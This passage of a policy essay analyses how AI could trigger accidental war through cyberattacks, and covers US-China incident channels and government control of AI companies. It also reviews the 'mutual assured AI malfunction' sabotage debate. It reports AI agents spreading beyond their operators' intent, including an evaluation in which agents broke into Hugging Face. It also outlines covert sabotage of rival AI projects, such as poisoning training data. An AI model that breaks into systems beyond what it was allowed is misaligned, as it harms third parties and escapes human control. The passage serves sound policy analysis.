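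Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The false report about China therefore got further than Joshi's confidence would suggest. But officials did correct it, even in the middle of a war and under the president whose judgement Wright distrusts. The case supports putting the chance of mistaken blame well above zero, but it doesn't show that such mistakes usually go uncorrected until someone acts on them.

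AI affects the president's decision on whether to retaliate mainly by leaving less time to make it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems can speed up escalation, overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, and amplify people's ordinary errors of judgement. An incoming missile might seem to require an immediate counterattack, but a blackout does not, and a president usually loses little by waiting a week for better evidence. Waiting becomes much harder if new attacks arrive every day and people are dying in hospitals without power.

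Being able to withstand an attack is therefore one of the better protections against a hasty reply. CSIS notes that CISA, the American agency that coordinates the civilian response, has no clear authority to direct other departments. It recommends a physical operations centre where officials could meet if digital communications failed, so that the government could get through the first days and have time to decide what to do.

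AI could make the last step, the use of military force, less likely or more likely. If AI makes serious cyberattacks quick to prepare, China could answer an American cyberattack with one of its own instead of missiles, which might keep the exchange from becoming a military conflict. But faster preparation could also allow several rounds of damage in the time diplomats used to have between attacks, and each round would give both governments more deaths to avenge.

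### Whether digital damage can now rival physical damage

The severity of the damage matters a lot, because the simplest explanation for past restraint is that victims could repair the damage. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is removing this protection. The "gray zone" is the range of hostile acts, such as spying and minor sabotage, that fall short of armed conflict. They think cyber operations have stayed there because people had to do the work. Analysts could study only so many targets, and a team of hackers could run only a few operations at once.

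Earlier research described a trade-off between speed, intensity and control in cyberattacks. Hackers who hurried usually did less damage or lost control of where it spread, while precise and serious attacks took slow preparation. Bahrami and colleagues think AI can improve all three at once, because it replaces the scarce labour that caused the trade-off. A state could then have attacks ready when its leaders wanted them, aim them at vital services, and repeat them.

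One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables ten electricity substations a day and engineers restore four, sixty will be out of action after ten days, even though all of them can be repaired. If the attacker can keep this up, the country is without power for as long as the campaign lasts, and the effect on a hospital is much the same as that of bombing.

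Recovery from an attack can be slow, which makes a war by mistake more plausible. A company can restore many office computers from backups at the same time, but engineers often have to reprogram industrial equipment piece by piece and check that it is safe to restart. After the 2022 attack on Viasat, the company had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems.

Permanent physical destruction is harder to cause by hacking. Many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no hacker can switch off. Hackers who got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut it down twice while trying to cause an explosion, and the shutdowns led to their discovery. In Ukraine, cheap Russian drones have done far more damage than Russian hackers. Ships and aircraft are more exposed than factories because they cannot always stop safely when something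 fails.

The cases that Bahrami and colleagues describe do not yet include a cyberattack that matched the effects of bombing. When American forces went into Venezuela, Caracas briefly lost power, but special operations troops decided the outcome. Four of the paper's five authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI agents, or for Cisco, which sells security products, so their employers benefit if people take the threat seriously. Still, an attack could weaken a government's restraint without matching a bombing campaign. One that kept the electricity off for weeks would put more pressure on a president to retaliate than any cyberattack on record.

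### Attacks that reach nuclear command systems

A war could also start by mistake if the victim correctly identifies the attacker but misreads its intent. This is most dangerous when the attack affects nuclear command and control systems, which are the satellites, sensors and networks that leaders use to detect an attack and give orders to their nuclear forces. Some of these systems also serve ordinary military operations.

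Suppose that during a crisis, one state sends AI agents into a rival's military network to disrupt its conventional forces. The agents spread further than their operators expected and disable a satellite link that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The rival cannot tell whether missiles are coming. It may conclude that the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear first strike, and that it has to use its own nuclear weapons before it loses them. This would be inadvertent escalation, since the attacker never meant to threaten the rival's nuclear force.

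AI raises the risk in two ways. It makes attacks on military systems cheaper, so states are likely to attempt more of them, and each attempt could hit the wrong system. Operators also understand the failures of autonomous agents less well than those of ordinary malware. They may be too confident that they can predict what an agent will do inside an unfamiliar network, or they may use one despite doubts because a rival is doing the same.

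The risk of accidental war depends more on the target than on the amount of damage. An attack on banks or hospitals could be terrible, but it would normally leave governments days to talk. A state that deliberately cripples a rival's ports or power grid has probably already prepared for war, so AI would not be the reason for the fighting. But after an intrusion near a nuclear system, leaders may have only minutes. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, American leaders would have to confirm the launch and decide whether to fire their own missiles before losing them.

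Attackers with good intelligence, such as the United States and China, can better recognise which systems to avoid. Other states know less about where a rival's conventional and nuclear networks meet, and some may be more willing to take the risk. A criminal or terrorist group might neither know which systems to avoid nor want to avoid them. If its agents reached a nuclear warning system while two states were already close to fighting, the victim could blame the other state, as in Wright's scenario, but with only minutes to decide how to respond.

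This danger currently looks small in the United States. Senior commanders have judged the cyber threat to its nuclear command minor, largely because much of the equipment is old and has few connections to other networks. But in the 1990s, a firewall weakness might have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. Modernisation will also add connections and commercial software, so the protection from old equipment will not last. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* sets out proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over any cyberattack with serious consequences.

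### The US-China incident channel

A quick and credible explanation could stop either kind of mistake, and both sides of the argument can support crisis communication. Wright wants much closer cooperation with China, and people who expect restraint often credit hotlines and back channels with helping to keep cyber incidents contained. The same worry about misunderstandings exists in China, where Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that, with so much mistrust between the major powers, governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

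US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Official talks then lapsed for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

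They announced the result during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The United States promised the same dialogue and channel in its own statement, but used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

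The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what Washington hoped to get from the arrangement. The US and China would share methods for testing models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later they had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. EconoTimes found no public document explaining who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared answers to these questions, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

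Bessent described a channel through which each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This would suit a case like the Australian one, because a government is fairly believable when it admits to an embarrassing accident. But the government could give a warning only once the company had told it about the incident. OpenAI's staff let the July evaluation continue despite an early warning, and the company publicly identified its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. A government relying on OpenAI for information might have had nothing to pass on during the attack.

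The channel would help less in Wright's scenario. If a criminal group used an American model to black out American cities, China would have no accident of its own to report. It could only deny responsibility, which it would presumably also do if it were guilty. To persuade Washington, China would have to offer evidence, perhaps from its own networks, and American officials would have to trust that evidence enough to delay a response.

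A channel also has to stay in use when relations are bad. The United States and Russia extended their crisis hotline to cyber incidents in 2013, but in 2024, during the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin said the hotline was not in use. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

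## Two views of how a government would treat its own AI companies

People disagree about how a government would treat its own AI companies after a serious incident. Some think that once voters could trace a disaster to an AI company, politicians would restrict the industry so heavily that research would nearly stop. Others expect the government to work more closely with the companies and seek more control over their technology, because it wants what they make and doesn't want a private business deciding how to use it.

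### The case for a crackdown

The essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues for the first view. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and responds to cynics who predicted that governments would do little about an AI disaster. The cynics argued that governments had done little to prevent the next pandemic, even though Covid killed several million people and badly damaged the world economy.

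The writer thinks the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear power station where a reactor partly melted, is a better comparison than Covid. Most people saw the pandemic as a natural event and at most blamed officials for handling it badly. Nobody has conclusively linked a death to Three Mile Island, but the accident gave campaigners an industry to blame, and in the writer's view the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. Large technology companies are already unpopular. If journalists could blame one of them for millions of deaths, the writer expects AI research to nearly shut down, and perhaps much of venture capital with it.

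In the discussion under the essay, the writer adds that few people think their government can prevent pandemics, but most regard a nuclear meltdown as something that should never happen. If voters see an AI disaster the way they see a meltdown, they will demand that the government do something, and the easiest response is to obstruct the AI companies. The obstruction would range in severity from requiring approvals like those for a new drug to imposing the obstacles that a company with a new kind of nuclear reactor faces. The lost economic growth might not deter Congress much, because voters notice new spending more readily than growth that never happens.

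The argument depends on blame more than on the number of deaths, so it fits some kinds of disruption better than others. If a company's own agents shut down hospitals, everyone would know whom to blame. If a foreign military unit did it with an open-weight model, voters would blame the foreign country, and a crackdown on American companies would be hard to justify. One commenter describes a scenario where blame is even less clear. A nuclear warhead explodes in a city, and experts disagree about whether an AI hacked its controls. A year later, the evidence that an AI did it is fairly convincing, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was.

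### How well the precedents fit

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The industry also kept expanding after the accident, from about 70 working reactors in the United States in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished many of the plants they had already started. The new rules were hardest on plants that nobody had begun to build. If AI followed the same course, companies that already had powerful models would keep them, and would-be competitors would find it very hard to train their own.

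Another commenter objects that much of the protest against nuclear technology was about weapons, yet the armed forces largely escaped the restrictions. The commenter suggests that an AI accident might similarly lead governments to ban the public from buying GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while the AI labs carried on as before.

After 1979 the American navy kept launching nuclear submarines, and the weapons laboratories kept designing warheads. According to the objection, there could be public anger and new laws, but the laws probably would not bind the organisations the government relies on.

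The writer also predicts that the response would resemble the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001 more than the one to Covid, with new security agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and a war in the wrong country. That comparison counts against the essay's conclusion. American intelligence agencies bought far more surveillance technology after 2001. Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law giving airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The airlines were victims, although they had been responsible for the security checks that the hijackers passed. If criminals misused an AI company's model, the company would probably call itself a victim too.

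Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or dangerous in order to study it, is harder to reconcile with the crackdown view. Many people suspected that Covid had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, yet American laboratories doing similar work faced no crackdown at the time. The writer says this was because Covid did not come from an American laboratory and the public did not draw the wider lesson. A commenter adds that the story was complicated and had no single clear failure for campaigners to point to.

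Later events fit the writer's theory about blame fairly well. In May 2025 President Trump, whose White House had just endorsed the laboratory theory, ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and paused it at home until new rules were ready. These restrictions followed blame, but five years late. The Obama administration acted faster in 2014, when it paused funding for some of this research within months of nonfatal safety lapses at federal laboratories. That pause lasted three years. So even a small accident can lead a government to halt work it funds. AI companies are mostly privately funded, however, and a government that fears falling behind China would find AI much harder to give up.

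### The case for drawing the companies closer

People who hold the second view often speak of soft nationalisation, which means government control over a company's decisions without ownership. A government may want to know what a new model can do, delay its release or use it before anyone else. It can get each of these separately, through a reporting duty, a contract or a security clearance. Seizing the company would add lawsuits, compensation claims and probably resignations, for little extra control. On this view, officials take more of these steps as their worries grow, without ever having to decide to nationalise anything.

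In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, described how a government could start overseeing AI companies informally. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In Herd's scenario, a couple of officials visit each leading company and explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress. They say the arrangement is unofficial and that they hope it can stay that way. The executives cooperate because they know the government could use the laws on exporting military technology against them. If AGI later seems close, the officials already know enough to take formal control.

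Herd thinks governments would want this control because they have wanted it over earlier technologies. By his account, the US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed the spread of missiles somewhat, and failed to contain cryptography. The cryptography example is a problem for his argument as it applies to open-weight models, since people can copy a model file as easily as encryption software, and far more easily than they can enrich uranium.

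He acknowledges that he is no expert in law or government and that he relied partly on chatbots for his view that existing law would be enough. That view therefore deserves little weight. He also leaves open whether governments would act in time and whether government control would be good. Fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances of a reckless release, but a few officials would hold enormous power, and the race with China could become more hostile.

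The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lays out this general expectation as a sequence of stages. The table compares these stages with what had happened in the United States by late 2026.

| Stage | What the government gains | American examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what companies are building | Voluntary testing of new models by a federal centre |
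| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model, and when | The June order to suspend access to two Anthropic models |
| Operational integration | Reliable use of models in secret work | Pentagon agreements covering classified networks |
| Seizure | Ownership or full command of the company | None |

The stages have not arrived in order, as the Pentagon had models on classified networks before anyone had settled who could delay a model's release. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable. Partial ownership could also come before seizure, since Trump showed interest in June in public stakes in leading AI companies, and his administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

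The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington further along. One is a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, particularly if its developer considers it unsafe to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Another is officials learning too late about a major training run or a jump in capability. The armed forces could come to depend on the models, and would then demand guaranteed access and the power to override a company's restrictions. The fourth is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

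None of these requires anyone to be hurt, so a government could tighten its hold on the industry in a year without a disaster. This is the biggest difference between the second view and the first. But the Cairo Review lists a catastrophic cyber incident among the conditions for outright seizure, so after a bad enough attack the two views could lead to similar predictions for the company responsible.

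Its case against seizure also assumes a fairly calm government. Disputes over compensation, liability and the constitution would deter officials who regard AI as an important industry, but would matter much less to a president who believed one company was about to build something that could decide a war.

### Why Beijing steers its companies

The Cairo Review argues that China has less need than the United States to take over its AI companies in a crisis, because it already has many other ways to direct them. Companies must register their models with the state. Officials can order a cybersecurity review, decide who gets computing power, steer government purchases or pass on guidance through the Communist Party. State-owned enterprises are building large computing centres that private companies may come to rely on.

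Seizing China's best AI companies could also destroy what makes them valuable to Beijing. They depend on talented engineers, open research and demanding customers. A state-run laboratory that lost its leading researchers and spent its time reporting to officials might fall behind even with all the computing power it asked for.

The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

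- a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance;
- a model causes a major safety or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan;
- American companies cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private ones;
- leading companies move their computing beyond the state's reach, for instance to data centres abroad.

Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licences, compulsory government access and limits on foreign customers before any formal takeover.

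China's treatment of its internet companies supports this. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start, and the next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion. They badly damaged both businesses without taking ownership of either. Steering can evidently be brutal, and in China a crackdown and closer control may be the same policy. An AI company that caused a disaster there could lose its founder, licence and foreign customers and still be training models for the state a year later.

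### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to punish an AI company that had caused no disaster. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

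The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep out products that someone might sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth acted on 27 February and 3 March, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barring defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the products from its systems.

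The courts have since split. The Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

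In August Lin ruled against the government again. She called its evidence "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

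On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The cause of the quarrel fits the second view much better, even though the quarrel looks like a crackdown. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes, and Anthropic would not agree. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that opened the way for their models on classified systems. Any company negotiating such an agreement that spring knew what had happened to Anthropic.

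The Pentagon gave up a capability it valued while ordinary customers could go on using Claude, which fits neither view well. The most likely explanation is that Hegseth could accept the loss because other companies were willing to supply similar models. If only one company had a model the military thought it needed, a ban would hurt the government more, and officials would have to choose between accepting the company's restrictions and overriding them.

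The ban may also have been less complete than it sounded. According to reports in June, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks, was using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had banned the company's products and was removing Claude. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. Both it and Just Security repeat earlier reporting, so the details are uncertain.

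### Private companies in government cyber operations

The US government has also begun to involve private companies in hacking. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of 6 March proposed a larger role for them in offensive operations, which Lawfare explains usually means acting on somebody else's network. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, turned part of this proposal into a programme under which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

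Before a company can carry out an operation it has proposed, two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review it and approve it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

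The memorandum does not mention AI, but Just Security points out that it does not exclude AI agents either, and expects the administration to be open to using them. Just Security recommends testing any such agents on realistic simulated networks, building in a way to shut them down, and telling Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. The programme began three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The idea dates from March, so it was not a response to the break-in, but the administration evidently wasn't deterred by it.

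The choice of targets could cause trouble with other governments. Officials are to treat a foreign hacking group as independent unless clear intelligence shows that it is part of a government or wholly directed by one. A Russian gang that sometimes takes orders from Russian intelligence could therefore qualify as a target. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, notes that it is hard to separate criminal hackers from the government in Russia. If an American company disrupted hackers it believed were only thieves, the Russian government might believe that the United States was attacking its agents.

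French critics object on broader grounds. France has long opposed letting companies retaliate against hackers. According to a summary by security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, France considered the practice destabilising in an earlier cyber strategy, especially when the target is in another country. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, calls private hacking back unacceptable. Puel (2026), in *Le nouveau projet de Trump ?*, compares the companies to corsairs, the private ships that once raided enemy trade with a king's permission. The critics complain that other countries would have no say over what these companies do on their networks, and propose that the European Union respond by building cloud and cyber defences under its own control.

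Government supervision partly addresses the older French objection to companies taking revenge on their own account. It does not resolve the complaint about sovereignty, because France would still not have consented to the operation. The memorandum requires a company to stop when an operation goes beyond what the directors approved, but its examples all involve a US person, a computer in the United States, or one under an American's control, and not, for instance, a French hospital's server. The operating procedures could fill this gap, and CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned soon after the memorandum's publication that the details still missing would determine whether the programme succeeded.

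The programme could also make a later crackdown less likely, because the crackdown argument depends on a private company being to blame. If a company's AI agents spread from a criminal's server to a hospital during an operation that two federal officials signed off on, the administration will find it awkward to blame the company alone. A crackdown would also lose the government a contractor in the middle of other operations.

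### What each view predicts after the next serious incident

Suppose an American company's agents shut down hospitals in several states for a week, dozens of patients die, and within days everyone knows whose agents they were. Both views predict an immediate order to stop the agents, with angry hearings in Congress and lawsuits in the first weeks. They differ on what would happen over the following year.

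| What to look for | If the crackdown view is right | If the closer-control view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspended model | Government agencies lose it along with everyone else | Agencies and approved companies keep it or get it back first |
| Training of more powerful models | Stops or slows sharply across the industry | Continues, with officials watching from inside the companies |
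| Who bears the new rules | All developers, including defence suppliers | Mainly newcomers, foreign customers and the public |
| Government contracts with leading AI companies | Shrink | Grow, with fewer restrictions on use |

Access is probably the easiest of these to check. If the public loses a model and the NSA keeps it, the commenters who expected the labs to carry on will have been right, however harsh the speeches in Congress. The crackdown view, which no event in 2026 has yet tested, would be supported if the agencies lost access too and the company's rivals had to stop training.

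Parts of the government could also respond differently. Members of Congress and state politicians answer to frightened voters, while the Pentagon and the NSA worry about China. A law that restricted commercial AI but exempted national security work would satisfy both groups. Under such a law, a start-up would face a crackdown, while a company with a classified contract would come under closer government control.

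## The view that rival states would sabotage AI companies

A foreign government cannot order an American AI company to hold back a model, but it can try to sabotage the company's work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that governments would do this. Dan Hendrycks is the AI safety researcher who worried about attacks on power plants and water systems. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

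*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in reply. Under MAIM, rivals act before anyone has attacked them, in response to another country's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

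### What a state would fear

On this view, a rival's superintelligence endangers a government whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself threatens every country.

A state could gain dominance through weapons that subdue other states even while their nuclear forces still work, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. AI might also end nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing where every missile submarine is. Hendrycks and colleagues call such dominance a strategic monopoly, because the winner would control the fate of the other states.

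The fear depends heavily on how fast AI could improve. They describe an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival that had been close behind might never catch up.

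In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the nuclear programme of China, a rising rival. It did not attack, so this is a weak precedent. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is a stronger one because it actually sabotaged a project that other states feared.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with espionage, such as reading developers' messages. They think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. Training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so engineers might blame a disappointing result on bad luck.

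If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then escalate to missile strikes on data centres, which the three think are probably unnecessary, and then to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They also list conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side should know the escalation ladder in advance, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build large data centres far from cities, and should improve their cyberattacks so that they never need to use missiles. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. States should also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, because both are harder to deter.

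One strange condition is that states should not protect their own AI projects too well. The idea follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this is awkward in practice, because security has to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and damage it.

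That gap is probably shrinking as AI gives criminals the skills of state hackers. A company that is vulnerable to Chinese intelligence in 2026 may also be vulnerable to a ransomware gang.

### The argument in three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the argument in a form that is easier to test. The paper takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

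| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

"Near-total loss of power" means the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its inventors predict.

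The first two premises matter most for the companies, because sabotage can happen whether or not the United States then backs down. Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, meaning at least six months. They also imply a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures are one researcher's judgements and have no date attached. The premises also affect each other, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

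### Whether China would expect the worst

China would have little reason to attack if it expected to stay close behind the United States. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* why a small lead may not be decisive. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Nuclear weapons would also be hard to neutralise completely, and Delaney thinks dozens of warheads could survive an attempt.

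Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that there would be a decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many small steps, with AI advancing much faster in some fields than in others. He says most Chinese experts also see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

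In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, argue that a recursion, in which AI does AI research, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for this, and that a government cannot stake its survival on the hope that they are all wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it would be irrational to fear a rival's lead. But the premise is about what Chinese leaders actually expect, and if Mazarr reads them correctly, they are not yet convinced.

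China would also have to notice the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that relied heavily on better algorithms. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistakenly sabotage a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service.

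Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the problem. They are right that MAIM did not create it. But under MAIM, an AI company's safety from sabotage would depend partly on how well a foreign intelligence service guesses what it is building, and even a company with no plans for superintelligence could be sabotaged.

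### Whether China would attack

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but no particular size of training run obviously justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because the United States could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an intelligence recursion. They answer the objection that a recursion might be over in days or weeks by saying that, in most projections, it would take months or years.

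They add that a vague line can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But rivals may have left the American grid alone because they had little to gain from blacking it out, which weakens this evidence. Delaney gives a better example, Russian aircraft flying near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would be.

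The risk of nuclear retaliation against China for sabotage also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy review under which the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Missile strikes would be more dangerous still, and Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Most governments now regard a large training run as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

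Cyber sabotage is much easier to imagine, because states already hack each other constantly. But it works less well as a threat. A government can show a rival its missiles, but not the flaw it would use to enter a data centre, because the company would then fix the flaw. If the government only claims to have a way in, the rival may think it is bluffing.

Defenders of MAIM can partly answer this by arguing that the fear of hidden sabotage could discourage a developer even if nobody claimed responsibility, and that a few small attacks would prove the attacker was able and willing to do more. But each small attack may use up a way into the developer's systems, and AI models that find and repair flaws will probably close the remaining ones sooner. That could leave China with only its missiles, which everyone can see but which it would be very reluctant to use.

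### Whether the United States would back down

Sabotage may only delay a project. A company can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and algorithms and chips keep improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI but probably not halt it for good, because developers will eventually need less concentrated computing power.

An earlier RAND critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raises a harder objection. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose winning is worth W, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and a sabotaged country loses an extra C beyond the project itself. Trying is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)W is greater than pC. If C is zero, even a 99 per cent chance of successful sabotage would not deter the country. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, C must be more than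 a quarter of W to deter it.

Some of that extra loss would be the money already spent. But if winning means dominating the world, a few hundred billion dollars is small by comparison. The saboteur would have to threaten something else the victim values, which would put it at the top of the escalation ladder, where war is most likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Burying a data centre, for instance, could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that did this while refusing inspections would also reveal its intentions. If the threats were aimed specifically at recursion, developers might choose slower and safer methods. Hendrycks and Khoja hope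 only to gain some years in which states can agree on something more stable.

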